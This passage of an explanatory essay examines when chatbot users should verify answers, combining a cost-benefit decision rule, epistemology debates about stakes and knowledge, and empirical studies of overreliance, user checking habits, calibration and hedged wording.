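A sample of 30 answers with no errors would be quite surprising if the true error rate were 10%, but not very surprising if it were 5%. When a sample of n answers contains no errors, a statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 30 answers, that limit is 10%. To bring it down to 1%, the agency would need about 300 answers without an error.

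*A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes a university course that teaches students to match their checking to the tool. Students verify every reference that a general-purpose chatbot produces from memory, because Gogovi puts the rate of invented bibliographic details in such references at 30–50%. For tools such as Elicit, which extract information from a paper they are given, students check a 25% sample spread across the different kinds of item, which Gogovi considers enough for most research purposes.

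The rule supports varying the effort in this way because p differs between the tools. Checking a fixed percentage is harder to defend, because what a sample reveals depends mainly on how many items it contains. A quarter of 1,200 items is 300, and if all 300 are right, the error rate is probably below 1%. A quarter of 40 items is only 10, and even if all 10 are right, more than a fifth of the 40 could be wrong.

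Checking only a sample also misses most errors. If the lawyer checks 8 of her 30 citations and exactly one of the 30 is false, she has a 27% chance of finding it. Sampling can help the agency decide whether to keep using the chatbot, but it isn't enough for a lawyer who could lose $3,000 over a single false citation.

### Cheap answers and costly checks

The lawyer needs three hours to check a list that the chatbot wrote in seconds. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* that this imbalance is a problem for science as a whole. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, which kept many unreliable papers from being written. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers as much easier to check. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference, so some reviews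 may need checking too.

Ma doubts that better AI alone will solve this. Paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) and others who profit from volume can keep using cheap, unreliable systems. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, but someone still has to run a better checker on each one. And when a paper doesn't clearly explain how its evidence supports a claim, every reader has to reconstruct reasoning that the author worked out once.

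Ma therefore proposes that authors publish a "blueprint" alongside each paper, a map linking each claim to its evidence and assumptions. This would take the author more time, but it would lower c for everyone else. The idea comes from a tool that mathematicians use to break a long proof into short pieces before putting it into Lean, a language in which a computer can easily check each step. Most other fields have no equivalent of Lean, and Ma's blueprints are meant to make arguments easier to inspect, not to prove them.

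Chatbot companies could also make answers easier to check, for instance by showing the tenant the exact rule that an answer relies on. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) argues that companies have a stronger incentive to make answers look trustworthy than to make them easy to check, because they compete for subscriptions and heavy use. This argument is theoretical, and a company whose customers had often lost money on wrong answers might see its interests differently.

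### Where the rule breaks down

Users rarely know p, which is the most obvious difficulty with the rule. The tenant has no error rate for questions like hers, but she can use the rule to work out how likely an error would have to be for the check to be worthwhile. With c at $4, d at 95% and L at $1,500, the answer is about 0.3%, or one in 350. She can be very unsure how reliable the chatbot is and still be confident that it makes errors more often than that. For the film, an error would have to be about 42% likely to justify a check. Not knowing p matters most between these extremes, where a plausible change in the user's estimate would change the decision.

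The loss may also fall on someone else. Suppose a letting agent passes the chatbot's answer on to the tenant. If it is wrong, the agent loses perhaps $50 in goodwill, so to the agent a check is worth $3.80 and costs $4. If the tenant's loss is counted too, the check is worth almost $118. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of workers who face this kind of choice. In the model, when the employer rewarded workers in proportion to how much they checked, more types of worker found it worthwhile to verify the AI's output, and AI lowered the quality of work in a narrower range of cases.

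Expected loss is a less reliable guide when a harm cannot be undone, because it is an average, and averages work well for someone who faces many similar risks and can recover from each. If the tenant has only $1,600 in savings, losing $1,500 would do far more harm than 750 people each losing a $2 parking fee. She could give L a higher value to reflect this, but it is hard to put any figure on a death or a permanent injury. It also matters when she would discover an error. She would find out in the cinema if the chatbot was wrong about the film, and lose very little, but she might not learn that it was wrong about her notice until after she had moved.

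Small errors can also add up, but this is not always a reason to check. For 1,000 questions like the one about the film, trusting the chatbot costs about $160, while checking every answer costs $800. The rule fails when one error leads to others. Someone planning a kitchen may accept a wrong measurement because it hardly matters for the first drawing, then use it to order the cupboards, the worktop and the sink. She should have included all of those in L when she accepted the measurement, but she probably didn't know then what she would use it for.

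People also cannot check everything. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which almost 90% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contained claims worth checking. According to *Alignment Debt* (2025), most research on trust and verification concerns high-stakes fields such as medicine and law, and there is less on the burden of routine checking over time. If the tenant has only half an hour for checking, looking up the film leaves her less time to check other things.

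### Whether high stakes change what one knows

Suppose the chatbot is right and the tenant has fairly good evidence for believing it. A friend tells her, "You already know it's one month, so why look it up?" Some philosophers would answer that she doesn't know, because so much depends on whether the answer is right.

*The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) summarises the best-known examples, Keith DeRose's bank cases. On a Friday afternoon you want to deposit a paycheck, but the lines at the bank are long. You remember being there on a Saturday a few weeks ago, so you say, "I know the bank is open on Saturday." That sounds fine. Now suppose you will be in serious trouble if the money isn't in your account by Monday. You have the same memory, but many philosophers think you should no longer say you know.

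DeRose's explanation, contextualism, is that the word "know" sets a higher standard in some conversations than in others, much as "tall" does when people are talking about basketball players. Jason Stanley attributes the difference to the situation of the person who has the belief. In *Precis Of Knowledge And Practical Interests* (2007), he observes that when someone faces a risk and a good outcome depends on her belief, we often feel she needs to be in a particularly good position to count as knowing. Classic invariantists reject both explanations and hold that stakes affect what she should do, but not whether she knows.

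Fantl and McGrath (2014), in *Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know*, defend a view close to Stanley's. They start from William Clifford's story of a shipowner who suppresses his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. They compare him with a museum visitor who reads on a placard that an old ship is still seaworthy. The visitor seems to know that it is, but a placard would not justify risking hundreds of lives. If knowing something means having enough support to act on it in one's own situation, then a shipowner with only that evidence would not know what the visitor knows.

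They support this with an imaginary conversation. The shipowner's son agrees that the ship is seaworthy, but asks what reason there is to think an inspection would waste money. His question sounds absurd, because inspecting a seaworthy ship can only show that it is seaworthy. Under the decision rule, he has accepted that p is zero, so no check that takes any money or effort is worthwhile. By the same reasoning, if the tenant knew her notice period, reading the lease would waste ten minutes. Reading it clearly isn't a waste, so she doesn't know her notice period.

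Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, agrees that practical interests affect knowledge, but thinks that long odds matter rather than high stakes. He knows what he had for breakfast, but he wouldn't bet on it at a billion to one. On his view, people often lose knowledge when it would be trivial to check before acting. The tenant's case fits this view well, because she would risk $1,500 to save $4 by skipping the check.

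These arguments depend partly on how people ordinarily use the word "know", and experimenters have tried to find out. Ángel Pinillos described a student who is about to submit a paper, and asked participants how many times he would have to proofread it before he knew that it contained no typos. People gave higher numbers when more depended on the paper. A review of the collection *Advances in Experimental Epistemology* describes a follow-up by Pinillos and Shawn Simpson, in which a mistake could lead either to a plane being hijacked or to a passenger missing an upgrade to first class. Again, people required more evidence when the stakes were higher.

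Critics doubt that such answers are about knowledge. A question about how often Peter "has to" proofread prompts people to think about how careful he ought to be. Shurakov also reports a finding by Porter and colleagues that the evidence people believe knowledge requires does not match how they use the word. Other experimenters kept the evidence the same, as in the bank cases, and asked whether the person knew. Their results were mixed, and any effect of stakes they found was small. Rose and colleagues, in *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, found little sign of a stakes effect in a study across several cultures.

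Shurakov repeated a newer kind of experiment, by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou. Participants imagined saying "I know the bank will be open tomorrow" and then getting a phone call. After a call about dinner and watering the plants, 7% withdrew the claim. After a call about an urgent bill, 53% did, although they had learned nothing new about the bank. When the call suggested that the bank had changed its hours, 95% did. In another version, participants imagined saying that a colleague, Peter, knew the bank would be open. The urgent bill was still the participant's own, so nothing had changed for Peter, yet 61% withdrew the claim. This is hard to reconcile with Stanley's view that Peter's stakes are the ones that matter.

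These effects are much larger than those in the earlier experiments. Still, someone who takes back "I know" may only mean "don't rely on me for this". Shurakov thinks Dinges and Zakkou have already shown why such explanations face difficulties. But almost half of the participants stood by their claim even when the bill was urgent, so ordinary usage doesn't clearly support either side.

Woodard argues in *Why Double-Check?* that people can know something and still have good reason to check it. In one of her examples, a student solves an equation, gets x = 15, and puts 15 back in to make sure. The student already knew the answer but is now more confident of it. A check can also make a belief harder to shake later, or protect it against a kind of error the first method could have missed. She points out that if checking destroyed knowledge, a well-prepared student going over her exam answers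 would know less than a classmate who had run out of time to check.

The hardest case for Woodard is a traveller who believes that the train at platform A goes to Manhattan. Checking would be a small nuisance, and getting on the wrong train would be a slightly bigger one, so he prefers to check. But if he takes it as given that the train goes to Manhattan, he has no reason to check. Fantl and McGrath's principle therefore implies that he doesn't know where the train goes. Woodard replies that knowledge permits a person to act on it but doesn't require them to, so he may either get on the train or check first. She thinks we should give up the principle if it rules this out.

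Woodard also discusses Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon who knows she has to remove the left kidney but looks at the patient's notes again before operating. Brown thinks the surgeon must check even though she knows. Woodard is sympathetic to this view but does not endorse it, partly because the duty to check might come from the surgeon's job rather than from anything about knowledge. Weatherson treats cases like Brown's as one of the three most serious objections to his theory, and answers them in a chapter called *Inquiry*.

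Woodard's view fits the decision rule better, because p can be small without being zero. The tenant may know that the notice period is one month and still face a small chance of error, which is enough to justify a check when $1,500 is at stake. But the dispute hardly affects what she should do. Fantl and McGrath would say that she doesn't know yet and Woodard would say that perhaps she does, but both views allow her to read the lease.

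### Whether people weigh costs in this way

Researchers used to explain overreliance mainly by mental shortcuts or misplaced trust. They hoped people would catch more AI errors if the AI explained its answers, but experiments mostly found that explanations made no difference or made overreliance worse. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice. If using an explanation to check an answer takes as much effort as solving the problem alone, many people will accept the answer without doing either.

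The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 online participants. Each participant saw a maze with four possible exits and an AI's suggestion of the right one. The researchers simulated the AI and made it right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could see the mistake.

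The first study used easy, medium and hard mazes, which were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Without an explanation, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in hard ones. The researchers had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too, so the study supported only part of their account.

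The second study replaced the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more effort to follow. People accepted more wrong suggestions with these than with the highlighted route, and did no better than people who had no explanation. In the third study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, though that is a small group.

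The fourth study varied the reward. Its 114 participants worked on hard mazes for a bonus of either $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger, as the decision rule predicts. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a perfect check is worth 10 cents at the higher bonus and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. At the studies' basic pay of $4 for 20 minutes, 10 cents would cover about 30 seconds of checking, and a fifth of a cent less than one second.

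The effect of the larger bonus is the best evidence that people were making a choice. With the harder mazes, people may simply have tried to check and failed. But a larger bonus doesn't make a maze any easier, so it must have changed how hard people tried.

The last study measured how much people valued explanations. Participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

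Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that mazes are low-stakes puzzles that some participants enjoyed, and that the explanations in their study always exposed the AI's errors. A chatbot's explanation of a notice period can be clear, easy to follow and wrong, and the tenant could read every word without finding the mistake, because there is nothing like a maze's walls to check it against.

Later work with language models supports this. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also caught more errors when an explanation contradicted itself, which, like the blue line in the maze, makes a mistake easy to see. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) suggests that sources reduce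 the effort of checking, while an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Effort is unlikely to be the only influence on whether people check AI answers. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates people who also copy one another. In the simulation, making checks easier did not by itself reduce the harm from overreliance, because people still saw others using AI without checking. When checks were made highly visible to others, almost everyone checked.

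*PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) uses a computer program to simulate how users weigh stakes against effort. Each of 200 simulated users works through 50 sessions of ten answers, drawn from real answers by people and by ChatGPT. For each answer, the program compares the benefits of accepting, checking and discarding it, based on how much the simulated user trusts that kind of source, how much effort the user has left and how much is at stake. Each check uses up some effort, which partly recovers between sessions, and checks are 80% accurate in determining whether an answer is true.

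| Simulated users | Share of answers checked | False answers accepted, medicine and finance |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0% | 17.1% |
| Limited effort | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited effort | 70.2% | 5.1% |

The simulated users with limited effort made about half as many checks as those with unlimited effort, and got about two-fifths of the benefit. On casual questions from Reddit, they accepted false answers as often as users who never checked. But Zerhoudi set the stakes at 0.95 for medicine and 0.20 for the Reddit questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and programmed the users to respond to them. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if people weighed stakes against effort in this way. Only observations of real users can show whether they do.

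## Whether people check more when more is at stake

People who use chatbots often say they check more carefully when an answer matters, but it is harder to find out whether they do. Surveys and interviews record what people say about their habits, and chat logs record what they type. Neither would show a tenant closing the chat window and checking the answer against her lease.

### What people say about their checking

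Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, recruited through the polling company YouGov in May 2025. Four of the six authors worked at Meta, which makes one of the chatbots in the survey. 947 people said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

Respondents rated how often they took each of seven steps, from searching online to discussing the topic with a friend. One step, asking the chatbot how confident it was, is barely a check. The "some of the time" group could include both someone who rarely took any of these steps and someone who looked up nearly everything.

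Warren and colleagues asked people what motivated them to double-check and let them choose several motives. Wanting accurate information for themselves was chosen by 58.5%, wanting to be sure before passing it on by 52.2%, and high stakes by 38.9%. The other 61% may still consider the stakes, since someone who checks an answer before sending it to a colleague is probably thinking about what would happen if it were wrong. But the 38.9% figure doesn't measure how much more people check when the stakes rise.

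When asked, 79% of people thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, and 77% about legal matters, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-playing and games. In a separate experiment, Warren and colleagues found that people trusted medical answers less than gardening advice. Both findings are about opinions, though, and people can distrust an answer without checking it.

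*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed people mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Among chatbot users, 38% said they always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% never did. Only 1.4% of the Americans always checked. The surveys differed in both their respondents and their questions, and it is easier to say "always" about checking in general than about particular steps. Some who said they always checked also admitted relying on chatbot summaries without checking them.

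A quarter of the participants said that how much they checked depended on the consequences of an error. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put their trust at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because an answer doesn't become less reliable when more depends on it, though the participant may only have meant that some errors aren't worth looking for. Someone who does treat unimportant answers as certain could run into problems later, for example by reusing an unchecked measurement to order kitchen cupboards.

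Interviews can come closer to showing what people do. For *Where Information Comes From*, researchers at CNTI, a centre that studies news and technology, interviewed weekly chatbot users in the United States and India and asked them to share their screens while they used one. Interviewees made the effort to check an answer when it contradicted what they had assumed or when the stakes were high. The researchers saw people confirm answers about legal rights or procedures with government sources or law firms. One American relied fully on chatbots only for things they didn't care much about.

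CNTI gives no percentages, because its interviews cannot show how common any habit is. But watching someone look up a legal rule is better evidence of checking than a survey answer. The tenant's question is also legal, so these interviewees might well have checked it.

### Surveys of workers

Surveys differ widely on how often people who use AI at work check its output. According to Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026), nearly nine in ten of more than 400 engineers and engineering students verify AI output before relying on it. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of more than 1,000 American workers review it rarely or only occasionally. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. Cawley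 (2026), in *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'*, reported in October that barely any workers verify the information AI gives them, which is hard to accept as a claim about workers in general.

Some of these figures may be compatible. A worker who usually checks AI output but skips it on busy days could reasonably tell one pollster that she verifies it and another that she has relied on it unchecked. The engineers' high rate of checking fits the idea that people check more when more is at stake, since engineering mistakes can be dangerous. But engineers also have good ways to test a result, which could also explain the rate, and an overall rate doesn't show whether they check more carefully when a mistake would be more dangerous.

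The sponsors have commercial interests. Omni Calculator, which ran the engineering survey, makes online calculators that people might use instead of a chatbot. KPMG advises companies on managing AI, so it gains if they worry about unchecked output. Resume Now, the source of the 35% figure, sells an AI résumé builder and has little reason to make AI users look careless, though a striking survey is also cheap advertising. HRD's *Less than 1 in 5 workers trust AI without human oversight* describes a survey by Connext Global, a supplier of outsourced staff, in which 70% of workers who use AI said that reliable AI involves human review. Even if Connext had no stake in that result, it wouldn't show that workers actually review AI output.

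### What people type

Chat logs avoid the problem of people misremembering or flattering themselves. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 489,283 chatbot answers together with the user's next message. The conversations came from one collection of chats with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and another of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to let researchers keep.

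In about three-quarters of the pairs, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user's reply engaged with it. A language model sorted these 368,644 replies. In 28.7% of them, the user questioned the answer, for example by asking for its source, or disputed it by pointing out an error or offering a correction. In the rest, the user carried on.

Biswas and Lin count questioning an answer as "checking", but this is a weak check because the user is asking the same system that gave the answer. The lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether its invented court decisions were real was checking in this sense.

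The logs also leave out a lot of real checking. They contain no clicks on links and no searches outside the chat, and an answer counts only if the user wrote something afterwards. Suppose a chatbot tells four tenants that they must give one month's notice:

- Anna closes the window and reads her lease.
- Beth closes the window and posts her letter.
- Carla reads her lease, finds that it agrees, and comes back to ask for help with the letter.
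- Dina reads her lease and replies that it says two months.

Three of them checked. Anna and Beth don't appear in the data, Carla counts as accepting the answer, and only Dina counts as disputing it. The share of answers that people check could therefore be well above 28.7%. It could also be lower, because many of the users who questioned an answer may have consulted nothing beyond the chatbot's reply.

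The model's sorting also contains errors. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the questioning labels and 92% of the disputing labels. But only one person reviewed the sample, and the audit did not measure how many questions and disputes the model missed.

Within these limits, the logs show that users vary a lot in how often they question answers. Biswas and Lin looked at 18,847 conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges. In the top tenth, users questioned or disputed at least 70% of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were the most likely to be in this group (14.0%), followed by those that began with a request for information (12.4%). Only 5.2% of conversations about writing were in it.

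Biswas and Lin did not measure stakes, so this result does not show that people check more when more is at stake. Someone writing a eulogy may care much more about the result than someone fixing a printer. Technical mistakes are also easier to notice, because a person who tries a suggested repair can see that the printer still doesn't work and has good reason to go back and say so.

Users disputed 34.6% of answers that came right after one they had disputed, compared with 10.1% of those that came after one they had accepted. To test whether disputing one answer put users on guard for the next, Biswas and Lin shuffled the replies within each conversation. If that were the cause, shuffling should have removed most of the gap, but about 18 of the 25 percentage points remained. Most of the repetition therefore comes from differences between conversations. Some have a more suspicious user, a harder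 subject or a run of poor answers, and these are hard to separate using the logs.

The answers often gave users little to check with. While 31.9% appealed to an outside authority with phrases such as "research suggests", only 1.33% contained a web address, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The true ratio is probably lower. In a small audit, about a third of the phrases the software flagged were false alarms, and correcting for this lowers the ratio to about 16 to 1. The saved records may also lack links that users saw. Still, a tenant who reads that "housing experts recommend" one month's notice has to find the experts herself, which makes the answer harder to check.

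Users were slightly more likely to question answers that appealed to authority than other answers. They also disputed answers with web addresses more often, but that may be because users who were already arguing with the chatbot asked it for links.

### Watching researchers at work

Finding out what people do outside the chat requires watching them. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) observed 16 academic researchers, mostly doctoral students, as they used chatbots for work they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one. Each spent half an hour on the task, sharing a screen and thinking aloud. The observers did not say beforehand that they were interested in whether participants checked the answers.

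For these researchers, the stakes depended largely on whether a claim would end up in their own work. Six of them put off checking until they needed to use the information, for example in a thesis. This is sensible under the decision rule, because much of what researchers read never reaches a thesis, and checking all of it would waste time. But they may build other ideas on a claim in the meantime, or forget that they never checked it. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the moment for checking "may never come".

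Some choices about what to check followed the stakes quite closely. One participant noticed that a summary named the wrong version of an AI model but let it pass because the difference didn't matter for the task. The same participant investigated where the paper's data came from, because they were reading the paper to understand the data.

Other choices depended on what the participants already knew. When a chatbot summarised a paper they had read, they checked points that clashed with their memory of it. When the paper was new to them, they often accepted the summary. One participant said that taking answers at face value was riskier on an unfamiliar topic, and an interviewer would have heard only that. But when a chatbot mentioned "participatory impact", the same participant said, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful", and did not check it.

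A successful check could also lead people to stop checking too soon. One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations from chatbots before, looked up one of four quotations in a response. It joined parts of two separate sentences from the same paragraph, which a strict reader would call a misquotation. The participant accepted it as correct and didn't check the other three. Even one perfect match would have been weak evidence that the others were accurate.

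Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is, and people may take more care when someone is watching. Thinking aloud also reveals only the decisions people notice making. Someone who reads an answer and moves on may never have considered checking it, so the observers probably missed many cases where participants didn't check.

### When an answer feels wrong

People check more when the stakes are high and when something feels off. High stakes only make an error more serious, but the feeling is a sign that there may be one, and it often suggests where to look. This helps because knowing where to start can be the hardest part of checking. *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering, who points out that workers checking AI output don't know whether it contains an error, or where. One of the observed researchers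 went back to a paper because the summary didn't sound like the paper's authors, which gave that researcher something definite to look for.

But people usually sense that an answer is wrong by comparing it with what they already know. The people CNTI interviewed noticed when a chatbot relied on old articles because they were already following the subject. Without that background, people may not notice an error. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 14% of users weren't sure whether they had ever come across a hallucination.

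Some invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose, as before, that 8% of answers are wrong. On a subject the user knows well, 70% of wrong answers feel off to her, and so do 10% of right ones. If an answer feels fine, the chance that it is wrong is

(0.08 × 0.3) ÷ (0.08 × 0.3 + 0.92 × 0.9),

or about 2.8%. On a subject she doesn't know, suppose that right and wrong answers feel off equally often. An answer that feels fine then still has an 8% chance of being wrong. She may be just as comfortable with it as she was on the familiar subject, but her comfort is no longer evidence of anything.

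When the stakes are high, an answer is worth checking even if it feels right to someone who knows the subject. If the tenant knew a lot about leases and the answer felt fine, reading her own lease would still prevent an average loss of about $40 and take $4 worth of her time.

The feeling can also depend on what people hope is true. If the tenant wants to move out next month, "one month" will sound right to her, while "two months" may make her check the lease. She would then catch a wrong answer unless it was the one she hoped for.

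People seem to respond to stakes best when they are obvious, as with a legal right or a claim that will appear under one's own name. The stakes of the tenant's question are easier to misjudge because it sounds routine. The answer is short and plausible, and she may not realize the question is a legal one. If she waits until something seems wrong before checking, she will probably post the letter. She would do better to treat her lack of knowledge as a reason to check.

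## Using confidence labels, warnings and prompts to decide what to check

Nobody can check every answer, and on an unfamiliar subject users may not notice when one is wrong. They could decide what to check by using a cue that comes with the answer, such as a confidence percentage, a phrase like "I'm not sure" or a highlighted word. For this to work, the cue must accurately reflect how often such answers are wrong, and it must differ between right and wrong answers. Users must also understand the cue as its designers intended.

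### What a confidence percentage measures

About 85% of the answers to which a well-calibrated model assigns 85% confidence are right. To measure calibration, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that are right. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band, is called the expected calibration error. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that traditional measures like this miss many calibration failures, especially when a model must repeatedly decide whether to act, gather evidence or verify a result.

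A well-calibrated percentage can still be useless for deciding what to check. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 85 right:

| Chatbot | Confidence shown | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| B | 96% | 75 | 72 | 3 |
| B | 52% | 25 | 13 | 12 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated. A user with time for 25 checks would come across about four errors if she picked at random from A's answers, which all carry the same label. If she checked the 25 answers that B marked 52%, she would come across 12. But she couldn't tell from B's label which 12 are wrong, and three more errors are among the answers marked 96%, which she would probably leave unchecked.

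B is better at discrimination, or separating right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, A scores 0.5, no better than chance, and B scores about 0.82. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that published scores for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. In its example, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would mean discarding more than half of the right ones. A user who checks doubtful answers instead keeps the right ones but spends much of her time confirming them.

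Like an overall error rate, a confidence percentage can be accurate for housing questions in general but misleading for questions that depend on a particular lease. Even an accurate percentage might not change what the tenant does. With a month's rent at stake, she should read her lease even if the answer is marked 99%, but she could accept the film's running time at 60%. A label is more useful when it could change her decision about whether to check. If an error would cost her $40, she should check an answer that B marked 52% and accept one that it marked 96%.

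### What people take from the wording

Chatbots don't usually show a model's internal confidence, so users have to judge it from the language of the reply. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well users do this. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers chose questions across a range of model confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

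People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were, and they were poor at telling which ones were wrong. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Little of the information in that internal confidence reached people through the models' explanations.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations for another 179 people. People were most confident when the explanation said "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure", and least confident with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but no better at spotting wrong answers. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating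 right answers from wrong ones. This simulation reused existing data, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot that always hedged accurately.

When the wording matched the model's confidence, participants made better estimates, but their own answers in the multiple-choice tasks were no more accurate. Most participants didn't know the subjects. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Someone who learns that an answer is doubtful needs a way to check it, as a tenant can by reading the lease, because their own guess may be worse.

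Small differences in wording can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Most writers probably use "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" interchangeably. If a model does too, its users will trust some answers much more than others only because of which phrase it used.

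In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues studied what people do when an AI answer begins with a hedge. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Some worked without AI, and the rest saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was wrong on four questions. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") and in general terms for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

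| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedge made a statistically significant difference compared with no hedges. It seems to have worked partly by making people check. In that group, people reported doing their own internet search for about 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. But they still relied too much on the AI. When it was wrong and hedged in the first person, they answered correctly 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people without the AI. People without the AI were also faster.

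Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so they carried no information about which answers were wrong. They raised accuracy because the AI was wrong so often that almost any extra caution helped. With first-person hedges, accuracy rose from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong and fell from 92.2% to 89.2% when it was right. Taking these rough estimates at face value, random hedges would help only if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time. If it were right 95% of the time, they would change accuracy by

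0.05 × 8.4 − 0.95 × 3.0 = −2.4 percentage points.

A more accurate chatbot therefore has to hedge on the answers that are likely to be wrong. A pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, also suggests that hedges prompt checking. People opened the cited source for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others, but only six people took part.

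People also disagree about why a chatbot hedges. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 102 thought the system could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was avoiding liability or trying to seem more human. Someone who interprets a hedge as legal caution has little reason to check that answer more carefully than any other.

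### Labels, percentages and sources

Warren and colleagues compared several kinds of cue in an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least once a month. Each person spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about how to care for a snake plant, how fast a block accelerates when pushed, or what dose of labetalol to take for high blood pressure. Some people saw a correct answer and others saw one with a clear error. The error in the gardening answer was advice to water the plant every day, and the error in the mathematical answer came from multiplying two numbers instead of dividing them.

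One group saw only the answer. The others saw one of these beside it:

- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree" or advice to double-check

The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. People who saw a high-confidence cue rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw a low-confidence cue rated it 3.62. Correct answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. An arbitrary label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither had much effect. This fits the earlier finding by Steyvers and colleagues that people can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them.

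The kind of cue made little difference. Simple labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages did, by about a seventh of a standard deviation. How accurate the answer seemed did not differ significantly between any two kinds of cue.

The researchers then told people whether the answer was right and asked again about trust. The differences between cues disappeared, and people now trusted correct answers far more than wrong ones, by almost two standard deviations. This is only weak evidence against labels, because someone who already knows that an answer is wrong has no further use for a confidence label. The small effects beforehand are more disappointing, because that is when a user has to decide whether to check.

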